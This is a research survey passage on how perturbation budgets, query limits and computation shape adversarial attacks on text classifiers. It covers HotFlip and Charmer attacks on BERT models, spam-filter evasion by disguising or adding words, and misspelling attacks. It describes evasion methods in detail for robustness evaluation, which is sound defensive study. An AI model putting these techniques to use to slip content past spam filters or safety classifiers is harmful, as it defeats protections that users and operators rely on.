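# Matching perturbation budgets to an attacker's resources when generating adversarial text

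## Adversarial text and the limits placed on an attacker

Adversarial text is text deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still understands it. The alteration can be as small as one letter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, attacked a program that sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. One story reported that the township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the program labelled it world news with 57% confidence. When the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP", the program labelled the story science and technology with 95% confidence. Such changes affect people much less. When paid readers sorted 600 stories, half of them altered in this way, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the untouched stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

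The target model is the model that the attacker tries to mislead. In most studies the attacker is a program that tries one change after another until the target model gives a wrong answer. Without limits, such a program would succeed trivially, since it could replace the Soweto story with a football report and get the label "sports". Researchers therefore limit what the attacker may do, and the limit they choose strongly affects how robust the model looks.

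### Edits, edit distance and the perturbation budget

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two, unless a study defines it differently, for example by counting words. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "Hello": "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1, and "Haloo" is at distance 2. The paper uses Levenshtein distance, the usual measure, which has no swap operation. Turning "Hello" into "Hlelo" therefore takes two Levenshtein edits, but only one in a study that counts a swap as one edit. Hamming distance is narrower and counts only replacements.

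The perturbation budget is the largest amount of change the attacker may make to a text, in a stated unit. Write x for the original text, p(x) for the altered one and b for the budget. The attacker must then satisfy

dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b

If the measure is edit distance and b = 2, the attacker may submit "Haloo" in place of "Hello" but not "Halooo". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses the same condition for certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the model's answer for a given text.

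Attacks often use much less than their full budget. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of a story's characters, but their attack needed to change only 4.18% on average to produce a wrong label. The budget would have allowed nine edits to the 98-character Soweto sentence, but the attack needed only one.

Two figures summarise an attack's results. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attacker gets the wrong answer it wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the guide to the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example that shows the different denominators. A classifier of film reviews got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before any attack. DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small spelling changes, then succeeded on 128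 of the other 157, so its success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. The model still classified 29 reviews correctly, so its robust accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%.

Neither number depends on the model alone. A failed attack means only that this search method (the procedure that chooses which changes to try, and in what order) found no change that worked, and a better method might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore a best case for the defender.

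### Access, queries and computation

The budget limits how much the text may change, but not how hard the attacker may search for a good change. That depends first on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, while with black-box access, the attacker sees only its outputs. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and in a label-only attack, just the final label.

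White-box and black-box access differ greatly in practice. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to calculate roughly how much each possible letter change would increase the model's error. HotFlip ranks every one-letter replacement this way with one forward and one backward pass through the model. A black-box attacker has to send each candidate to the model as a query. Comparing every option for the first replacement in a 50-letter text takes 1,250 queries. If the attacker sees only labels, it also can't distinguish a change that lowers the model's confidence in "world" from 57% to 51% from one that does nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that white-box attacks on image classifiers generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries.

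Real services rarely allow that many attempts from one user. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. Many studies therefore set a query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one text.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can run it any number of times, but is limited instead by the computation budget, which caps processing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records the number of passes through the model, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations separately, because an attack can use little of one and a lot of another. Money affects all of these limits, since an attacker can use it to buy accounts for sending queries and hardware for searching, and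 to shorten the wait.

Researchers disagree about whether limits on an attacker's computation should count. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence an attack breaks in ten seconds is no more robust than one it breaks in one second. Carlini and colleagues likewise think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. More recent work leans towards counting computation. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) include computational effort in the definition of an attacker, alongside knowledge and perturbation limits. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) objects to measuring success rates at a fixed query budget because this treats all attacks as requiring equal effort. The disagreement seems to be mostly about scale, since nine extra seconds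 of processing won't stop an attacker but needing a year instead of an afternoon might.

### How the number of possible texts grows

Differences of that size arise quickly in text. Take a text of n letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and allow replacements only. To change exactly k letters the attacker picks k positions out of n, and each position then has 25 alternatives. The number of possible texts is

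C(n,k) × 25^k

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The last column supposes an attacker who can check a thousand texts a second.

| Letters changed in a 50-letter text | Possible texts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | about a second |
| 2 | 765,625 | about 13 minutes |
| 3 | 306,250,000 | about three and a half days |
| 4 | 89,960,937,500 | nearly three years |

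A budget of three changes also allows every text with one or two, though these add little to the total. Allowing insertions and deletions adds more. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive a bound by which a single insertion, deletion or replacement gives up to 2,727 texts here, about twice the count for replacements alone.

Practical attacks take shortcuts to reduce the number of queries. Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built, first puts a test character at every position in the text, including the gaps between letters, to see where the model is most sensitive. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions, tries every character of the alphabet there, adopts the single change that hurts the model most, and starts again from the altered text. On the 50-letter example, this takes roughly 640 queries per edit, so three edits take under 2,000 queries instead of 306 million. The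 attacker gives up certainty, because a step-by-step search can miss a pair of changes that work only together. Beam search misses fewer because it follows several promising sequences of changes at once. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that wider beams find better solutions but take longer.

Every text the attacker may use at a budget of two is still allowed at three. A larger budget therefore gives the attacker more texts to search but also more that work, so the table should not be read as showing that the attacker's job gets harder. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the experiment itself, since an attack whose success ever falls as the budget rises probably has a flaw. They advise plotting accuracy against the budget rather than reporting one point. Such a plot is one form of security evaluation curve.

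### Two readings of a budget

Suppose a study sets a budget of b = 3. One possible reason is that the budget describes the attacker's means, and the attacker lacks the resources for a fourth change. This makes sense if each change leaves the attacker worse off, as when a spammer must swap a persuasive word for a duller one.

The other answer concerns the reader. Three changes may be as many as a person will overlook, or as many as the text can take and still do its job. Asking people is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains, so researchers use a distance limit as a stand-in for human judgement. It is a rough one. Changing "the shop is now open" to "the shop is not open" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, also made one edit, replacing a Latin "a" in "paypal"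 with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, and Google Translate rendered the word in Russian as "father". There a reader had nothing to notice. (A character that looks the same, or nearly the same, as another but has a different code is a homoglyph.)

Going unnoticed and staying usable are also different requirements. Gilmer and colleagues arrange attackers from most to least constrained. The most constrained must make changes that nobody can detect. Others may make obvious changes if the content survives, or write something from scratch if it looks genuine or carries the intended message. The least constrained may use any input. Their example of an attacker who must preserve content is someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector, whose viewers will tolerate odd cropping because they want to see the fight. Email spam needs only to deliver its advertisement. Gilmer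 and colleagues looked for a real system in which the attacker had to be undetectable and, as of 2018, found no convincing example. If they are right, many small budgets are stricter than the limits on the attackers they are meant to represent.

Some budgets reflect neither an attacker's means nor what a reader will tolerate. Schwinn and colleagues observe that perturbation limits also keep an experiment informative, since an attacker without any limit can usually get past every defence. That is a good reason to choose a number, but it concerns only the experiment. Distance limits suit attackers who need to preserve a particular message. *AdversariaLLM* finds them of little use when the attacker composes the whole input, as in most attacks on chatbots.

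### Stating the attacker's limits

The general advice is to write all this down before measuring anything. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and justifies any distance limit. They say the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They also say attack papers should keep to the defender's stated limits, because beating a defence at a larger budget than its designers claim it withstands is useful research but does not disprove their claim. Vassilev, in a 2025 presentation for the US standards agency NIST, also separates knowledge from capabilities and counts query access as a capability.

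Gilmer and colleagues want the rules for an attacker to be precise and to come from at least one real system, and they want researchers to ask whether the attacker has an easier way. Their best-known example is an attacker who subtly marks a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, when knocking the sign over would work. For text, they praise earlier work on spammers who misspelled telltale words, because real spammers were doing this. Carlini and colleagues concede that the standard distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under a small, exact budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, though passing the test proves much less. Both positions can be right, as long as nobody presents a limit chosen for convenient measurement as a description of a real attacker.

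Roth and colleagues found no standard attack scenarios in the text literature, with each paper setting its own constraints. This makes published success rates hard to compare, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, still warns that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. An experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues shows how much a single constraint can matter. They ran the Charmer attack against a defence that groups similar spellings together, under five rules from earlier studies, such as leaving the first letter of each word unchanged. The attack succeeded on 0.96% of texts. When they dropped the rule that confined changes to lowercase English letters, but kept the same limit on edit distance, success rose to 98.09%.

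### Does the number of edits track the attacker's resources?

Making more edits may indicate a stronger attacker when each edit uses up resources. But a program can type ten wrong letters as easily as one. Most of the effort goes into finding which letters to change, and an attacker with more resources for that search may end up changing fewer. Results from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for attacks on a news classifier built on the language model BERT, suggest this.

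| Attack | Attack success rate | Average edit distance | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 s |
| Charmer-Fast (tries 1 position per step) | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 s |
| Charmer (tries 20 positions per step) | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 s |
| An older method by Pruthi and colleagues | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 s |

The two versions of Charmer give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how many positions they try. The longer search took nearly three times as long, succeeded slightly more often and needed about one edit fewer. On another dataset, however, it used slightly more edits on average (1.55 against 1.36), apparently because it also succeeded on hard texts where the faster version had failed. The slowest attack, in the last row of the table, beat neither version of Charmer on success or on edits, so processing time helps only an attacker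 with a good search method.

So a cap of, say, four edits might exclude the crude attacker and let the well-equipped one through, the reverse of what one would expect if edits measured resources. For each of the seven cases that follow, the question is whether the number of changed characters tracks the attacker's resources. The first case is spam, where there is a fair argument that every changed word leaves the attacker worse off.

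## Spam filters: an attacker who pays for each changed word

The most popular spam filters of the early 2000s added up evidence from single words. The most common kind, the naive Bayes filter, gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word twenty times as common in spam gets a weight of about +3, one twenty times as common in legitimate mail gets about −3, and one equally common in both gets zero. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. Any filter that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is a linear filter, however its designers chose the weights.

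A spammer can lower an email's total weight by disguising a word with a high weight so that the filter does not recognise it, for example by writing "che4p" for "cheap", or by adding a word with a negative weight, such as "meeting". The studies below count changes in words, not characters, so each of these is one change, although "che4p" takes one character edit and adding "meeting" takes eight, counting the space. Disguising a word that occurs five times in an email also counts as one change, even though the spammer must edit all five occurrences, because these filters record only whether a word is present.

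### Weighing the cost of a disguise against the gain

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which every change to an email costs the spammer something and every spam that gets through earns something. The costs represent lost persuasiveness, since a message altered enough will no longer sell the product. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the email past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.

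The budget then depends on how much a success earns the spammer and how much each change costs. In the main experiment each success earned 20 units and each added word cost one, so the spammer could afford 20 words. In a second version each added character cost 0.1 units, so the spammer could afford 200. In a third, the spammer replaced words with synonyms at one unit each.

When all words cost the same, the attacker can easily find the cheapest disguise by taking the most helpful word first, then the next. When costs differ, this becomes a knapsack problem, like packing a bag with items of different sizes and values, and nobody knows a fast exact method for solving those. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the word weights, which let a program build a nearly exact answer from the answers to smaller problems. The slowest of the three versions took about half a second per email and the other two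 took under five milliseconds, so computation hardly limits this attacker.

The attack was tested on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481. It missed 408 when the spammer could use synonyms, 477 when the spammer could add 200 characters, and all 481 when the spammer could add 20 words.

The researchers also built a filter that anticipates this spammer. For each incoming email, it estimates how likely it is that the spammer produced it by making the smallest change to another message that would get past the ordinary filter. The new filter missed 93 spam messages under the added-word attack, one fewer than the ordinary filter missed with no attack. However, this result assumes that the spammer follows the predicted strategy exactly and does not notice that the filter has changed. When the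 researchers let both sides adapt in turn over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers overused words that the filter associated with legitimate email, which made those words look like signs of spam. When spammers stopped using them, the filter associated the words with legitimate email again.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the gain of 20 and the price of one per changed word rather than measuring them from a real business. The spammer in their model also knows every weight in the filter. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could roughly guess the other's parameters.

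### Finding a cheap disguise by sending test emails

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who does not know the filter's weights but can open an account behind the filter, send test emails to it and see which ones arrive. This is a label-only attack, and each test email is a query. The spammer starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

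Let s be the email that makes the best sales pitch, and x some altered version of it. Lowd and Meek define the cost of x as a weighted sum of the changes:

cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − s₁| + c₂|x₂ − s₂| + … + cₙ|xₙ − sₙ|

Each xᵢ describes one feature of the email. For a word, xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The weight cᵢ measures how much changing that feature hurts the attacker, so the product's name would have a higher weight than most other words. If every weight is 1, the cost is the number of words changed, and a limit on it is a perturbation budget in words.

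The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any email that the filter lets through. The spammer wants to find an email at that cost, or at most k times that cost, using a polynomial number of queries, which means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting emails. With 30 words, trying every combination takes over a billion queries, while a method that needs the square of the number of words takes 900. With 1,000 words, the first method is infeasible and the second takes a million queries. A polynomial method can still be impractical, since a million queries may be more than any spammer can send.

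Giving every changed word the same weight is convenient, but the assumption that each change hurts the spammer fits disguised words better than added ones. Disguising the product's name probably loses sales, while adding ten harmless words at the bottom of the message may lose very few. Lowd and Meek note that spammers were already adding whole paragraphs. The general formula can give these changes different weights, but the spam experiments below set every weight to one.

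#### Features that can take any value

For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero. The number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The spammer starts by turning one of the two given emails into the other, one feature at a time, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The spammer repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's two values to find an email almost exactly on the filter's boundary, then moves a known distance away from the boundary. From there, the spammer moves each of the other features until the label changes again. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight, so the spammer can work out the relative weights of all the features from these distances.

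After that, the spammer needs to change only one feature of the ideal email, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and only far enough to get through the filter. If one feature lowers the filter's total by 3 for each unit of cost and another lowers it by 2, the spammer does better to change only the first.

#### Words that are present or absent

That shortcut fails for words because adding "meeting" helps a spammer only once, and then the spammer has to find another word. Learning about the filter also becomes much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

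Suppose three words have weights 4, 7 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any email whose total exceeds 13. The fourth word can change the filter's decision, because an email with the first and third words totals exactly 13 and the extra 0.5 puts it over the threshold. If the threshold were 12, the fourth word could never change the decision, because no combination of the other three totals 12. Finding out whether a low-weight word matters therefore means finding out whether some subset of the other weights adds up to an exact number. With thousands of words, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

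A spammer does not need to know which words matter, though. When every word costs the same to change, Lowd and Meek's second method always finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using only polynomially many queries. It starts from the email that the filter lets through, treating it as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam. It then tries undoing each change, and leaves it undone if the filter still lets the email through. Next it tries to replace each pair of changes with a single new one that also gets through. It repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

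Suppose the ideal spam is 6 points over the threshold, so two changes worth 3 points each would be enough. The search has reached a disguise with five changes worth 1.4 points each, or 7 in total. Undoing any one of them leaves 5.6, which is too little. But two of them are worth only 2.8 together, so the search can replace them with one worth 3. That gives four changes and 7.2 points. Another replacement gives three changes and 7.4 points. The search can then undo the last weak change, which leaves two changes and the 6 points it needs.

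The general proof uses the same comparison. Let D be the number of points needed and m the number of changes in the best disguise. Those m changes are worth at least D together, so one of them must be worth at least D/m. Now suppose the search has stopped at a disguise with more than 2m changes. It cannot undo any of them, so if it leaves one out, the rest are worth less than D. At least 2m changes remain. Arrange 2m of them in m pairs, and some pair must be worth less than D/m. The search could have replaced that pair with the better change, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises share.)

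*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended this work beyond linear filters to any filter for which either the blocked emails or the permitted ones form a convex region. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The method searches directly for a small change that gets an email past the filter and does not try to reconstruct the filter.

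#### The spam experiment

For their own test, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labelled. They used a naive Bayes filter, which derives its weights from separate word counts, and a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Each used almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of the legitimate test mail, a high figure partly because the volunteers labelled messages inconsistently.

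Trying every possible replacement would have taken too many queries, because a disguise with 50 changes and a dictionary of 23,000 words allows about 28 million replacements. The researchers therefore wrote a version that records which changes have failed and tests far fewer pairs, while keeping the guarantee of at most twice the minimum. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Words changed, median (maximum) | Queries, median (maximum) |
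|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 (723) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 (761) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 (759) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 (49) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most frequent | 12 (72) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 (64) | 9,000 (78,000) |

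The theory guarantees a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum, but in the experiments more than half were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst cost 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a starting point near the filter's boundary (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from different emails.

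A spammer who limited the word list to the 1,000 most frequent words needed roughly a tenth as many queries, but had to change 11 more words against naive Bayes and two more against maximum entropy.

### Paying in queries instead of words

Even 9,000 queries is a lot for one email, but spammers send the same kind of message to millions of people and can reuse what they learn. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study on the same Hotmail data, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that a spammer could add to any message. They measured how many of these words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

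A spammer who can't query the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, apparently because so many spammers were already using them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who can query the filter can take an email that it only just blocks, add one word at a time, and note which words get the email through. A longer version of this attack also ranks the words and keeps the strongest.

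| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public word counts | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Tests words and keeps the first that work | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Tests words and keeps the strongest | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The top row overstates how well the guesser would do, because it gives the best result from four collections of English text, and the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. Even so, a spammer who can send more queries needs to add far fewer words. If a tester limited the attacker to 20 added words, the guesser would fail against both filters at this standard, while a spammer with about 4,300 queries would succeed against the maximum entropy filter.

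The table also shows that which filter is safer depends on whether the spammer can query it. Maximum entropy is harder to beat by guessing, and it is also more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms. But it is much easier to beat than naive Bayes when the spammer can send queries. Lowd and Meek attribute this to its large weights. Its single best word supplied 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for the best word against naive Bayes. A spammer who tests thousands of words will find such a word, while one who guesses is unlikely to.

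Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for getting ten million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Later attacks on other models use far fewer queries.

The lists also go out of date. When the spammer could add up to 100 words from a list of the strongest, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After the researchers retrained both filters on examples of the attack, each blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack, but the spammer in this test kept using the old list. Lowd and Meek could only assume, "and hope", that retraining a filter is quicker than finding new words.

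### Drawing the whole curve

A single budget, such as Dalvi's 20 words, shows how a filter performs against a spammer with one particular balance of costs and gains. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets out a procedure for testing a filter over a range of budgets. The filter's designer first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then uses these to work out the best attack. In the paper's spam example, the attacker wants to get as much spam as possible through, knows the filter's words, weights and threshold, and can add or disguise any words, up to n_max per spam email. The attacker cannot alter legitimate emails or the filter's training data.

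For a linear filter the best attack is simple. Write wᵢ for the weight of word i, and w₀ for a constant that plays the part of the threshold. The filter computes

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and lets the email through if g(x) is below zero. The attacker goes through the words in order of the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. If a word with a positive weight is present, the attacker disguises it. If a word with a negative weight is absent, the attacker adds it. Other words need no change. The attacker stops after n_max changes. No other choice of n_max words can lower the score further, because each word contributes to the sum independently of the rest.

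#### A filter with six words

An example filter uses only six words, with invented weights: "pills" +3.0, "cheap" +2.0, "free" +1.5, "meeting" −2.5, "agenda" −1.0 and "thanks" −0.5. The constant w₀ is −0.5. An email containing "pills", "cheap" and "free" scores 3.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 6.0, and the filter blocks it.

With one change allowed, the attacker disguises "pills", and the score falls to 3.0. With two, the attacker also adds "meeting", and the score falls to 0.5. With three, the attacker also disguises "cheap", the score falls to −1.5, and the email gets through. The table also includes two milder spam emails.

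| Words in the email | n_max = 0 | n_max = 1 | n_max = 2 | n_max = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills, cheap, free | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| cheap, free | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| pills, thanks | 2.0 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Spam that the filter still blocks | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last row, plotted against n_max, is a security evaluation curve. To draw one for a real filter, the designer trains it on one set of emails, applies the best attack to every spam email in another set, and measures how well the filter does. The designer starts at n_max = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy test, and repeats the attack and measurement for each higher value.

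If every changed word costs one unit, Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost is three, two and one for the three emails above. At each n_max on the curve, the filter still blocks exactly those emails whose minimal cost is higher than n_max. A designer who accepts Dalvi's prices can read the curve at 20 words, one who thinks spammers earn twice as much can read it at 40, and both can do so without running the test again.

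For the third email, Dalvi's spammer would stop after the one change needed to get it through, since any more would cost money and gain nothing. Biggio's attacker uses all three changes and pushes the score down to −4.5. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) defend this for security testing, arguing that an attacker will want the filter to be confidently wrong. The extra margin is useful to a spammer who is unsure of the filter's weights, but it gets no more emails through if the spammer knows them exactly.

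#### Two kinds of filter with the same accuracy

Biggio and colleagues compared two ways of training a linear filter. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between spam and legitimate mail, and logistic regression fits the probability that an email is spam. They trained each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which gave eight filters. They used the first 10,000 emails by date from TREC 2007, a public collection, for training and the next 10,000 for testing. Since blocking a real email does more harm than missing a spam, they measured how much spam each filter caught at false-alarm rates between zero and 10%.

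Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so accuracy gave no help in choosing the most robust one. In Lowd and Meek's experiment with queries, choosing by accuracy would have led to the wrong filter. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best of the eight at every n_max above zero, but every filter let through all the test spam somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. No single training method is always best, either. Maximum entropy is another name for logistic regression, so the method that did best against Biggio's attacker is the one that Lowd and Meek had found easier to evade than naive Bayes.

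A designer seems to need to simulate an attack to tell whether a filter is robust, rather than just inspect its weights. If no word has a very large weight, the attacker should have to change more words. Lowd and Meek found some support for this. When they trained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, their attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. But *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes an experiment with 200 linear classifiers in which the evenness of the weights had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed. In the same study, simulating attacks while choosing which words the filter should use made spam filters harder to evade, without significantly reducing ordinary accuracy.

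Biggio and colleagues ran their attack on lists of ones and zeros representing the words in each email. This is much quicker than rewriting thousands of messages, and the filter gets the same input either way. But nobody had to read an email with 40 words added or disguised, so the curve does not show whether the spam would still sell anything.

### Must the spammer know the weights?

A spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter needs to change far fewer words than one who guesses. In the six-word example, a spammer who guesses might add "agenda" and "thanks" and disguise "free". Those three changes lower the first email's score from 6.0 to 3.0, but a spammer who knows the weights can get the same reduction by disguising only "pills". Lowd and Meek's guesser needed 149 words to get past a filter that nine well-chosen words could defeat.

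Yet a spammer can get much of the benefit without seeing the filter. In *Adversarial Feature Selection*, the attacker trained a substitute filter on 500 emails, a fifth of the number used for the real one, and attacked the substitute. Changes of up to 20 words almost always worked on the real filter too. The attacker still had to know which words the real filter used, at most 400 in the test. A spammer facing a filter with 290,000 features would presumably do worse.

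The usual justification for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge is that it gives the worst case, which Biggio and Roli describe as an upper bound on the damage. This bound is more reliable than usual for a linear filter, because the attack finds the best possible changes rather than the best ones a search happened to reach. If an email stays blocked at n_max = 10, no choice of ten words from the filter's list would have got it through. Assuming perfect knowledge also means the designer doesn't have to guess how much spammers know, which may change at any time.

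Biggio and Roli give an example of how a weaker test can mislead. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. The attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, and they attributed the low rate to the detector's non-linear design. But their attack was suited to linear detectors. Later attacks that followed the slope of a non-linear detector's own score did get past detectors of this kind.

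The same caution applies to newer spam filters. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model, against mild word substitutions, spacing changes and the addition of a short harmless phrase. The filter usually still classified the messages as spam with high confidence. The paper warns against concluding that such filters are robust in general, and the Charmer attack supports that warning, since it fooled a news classifier built on the related model BERT almost every time. In tests on text-message spam, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that support vector machines and two other older methods fell below 20% accuracy under every attack, while BERT held up well against visible changes. This is encouraging for BERT, but it does not show how BERT would perform against the strongest possible attack.

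Planning for the worst case can lead a designer to choose the wrong filter. Of Lowd and Meek's two filters, that designer would choose naive Bayes, because it takes 29 well-chosen words to defeat and maximum entropy takes nine. But if the spammers can only guess which words will work, maximum entropy is the better choice, because it catches more spam and takes more words to evade. A designer with some idea of how many test emails a spammer can send would do better to draw a curve for each level of knowledge, as *Adversarial Feature Selection* does for perfect knowledge and for the substitute filter.

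The worst case also covers only the moves that the model allows. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their message in an attached picture around 2005 and sent large amounts of this spam in 2006 and 2007. A text-only filter misses the telltale words in the picture even though the spammer disguised none of them, so no value of n_max describes the attack.

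## Misspellings: one or two per sentence, or one in every word

A spammer who disguises the product's name may lose a sale. Ordinary misspellings are less risky because most readers understand words like "beuatiful" without effort, so the spammer has no obvious financial reason to limit them. Researchers who simulate misspellings instead base their limits on what people can read, but those limits differ widely. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) allowed one or two edits per sentence, while *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one in every word.

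Both groups attacked BERT, which dates from 2018, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The figures are still useful for comparing budgets, because Jones's group could compute the exact worst case for their own defence, so we can see how much an ordinary search misses.

### Counting the allowed texts

Both sets of rules rely on reading research suggesting that people can usually make out a word with scrambled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker swap two neighbouring inner letters, drop one, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. The attacker may not change words shorter than four letters or very common words such as "with". Jones and colleagues allow any letter as a replacement and also allow changes to short and common words.

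Take the sentence "the movie was miserable", and suppose a word has m inner letters and no double letters. The attacker can add any of 26 letters in m + 1 places, but m of the results are duplicates, since adding an "o" before or after an existing "o" gives the same word. That leaves 25m + 26 insertions. There are also m deletions, 25m replacements and m − 1 swaps. With the unchanged word, this comes to

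52m + 26

| Word | Inner letters | Possible forms |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 3 | 182 |
| was | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 7 | 390 |

The attacker chooses a form for each word independently, so the sentence has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 variants, the total Jones and colleagues report. Under the stricter rules the attacker can change only "movie" and "miserable", so there are at most 182 × 390 = 70,980 variants, and fewer once replacements must come from neighbouring keys.

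Jones and colleagues report that real film reviews have an average of about 5 million variants with up to two misspelled words, and 10 to the power 97 with one misspelling in every word. Each extra word multiplies the second count, so the longest reviews dominate that average. The larger budget limits what an attacker may submit, but the attacker will run out of resources for searching long before trying every text it allows.

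### One or two chosen letters

For a single edit, Pruthi and colleagues try every possibility, so the result is the exact worst case under their rules. For two edits they use a greedy search, which keeps the single edit that leaves the model least confident in the right answer and then tries every edit in the remaining words. On "the movie was miserable", with any replacement letter allowed, this takes at most 570 queries for the first edit and 389 for the second, while trying every pair would take about 71,000. A greedy search can miss the most damaging pair, so the true accuracy at two edits may be lower than the measured one.

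The main test asked BERT whether a film review was positive or negative.

| System | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
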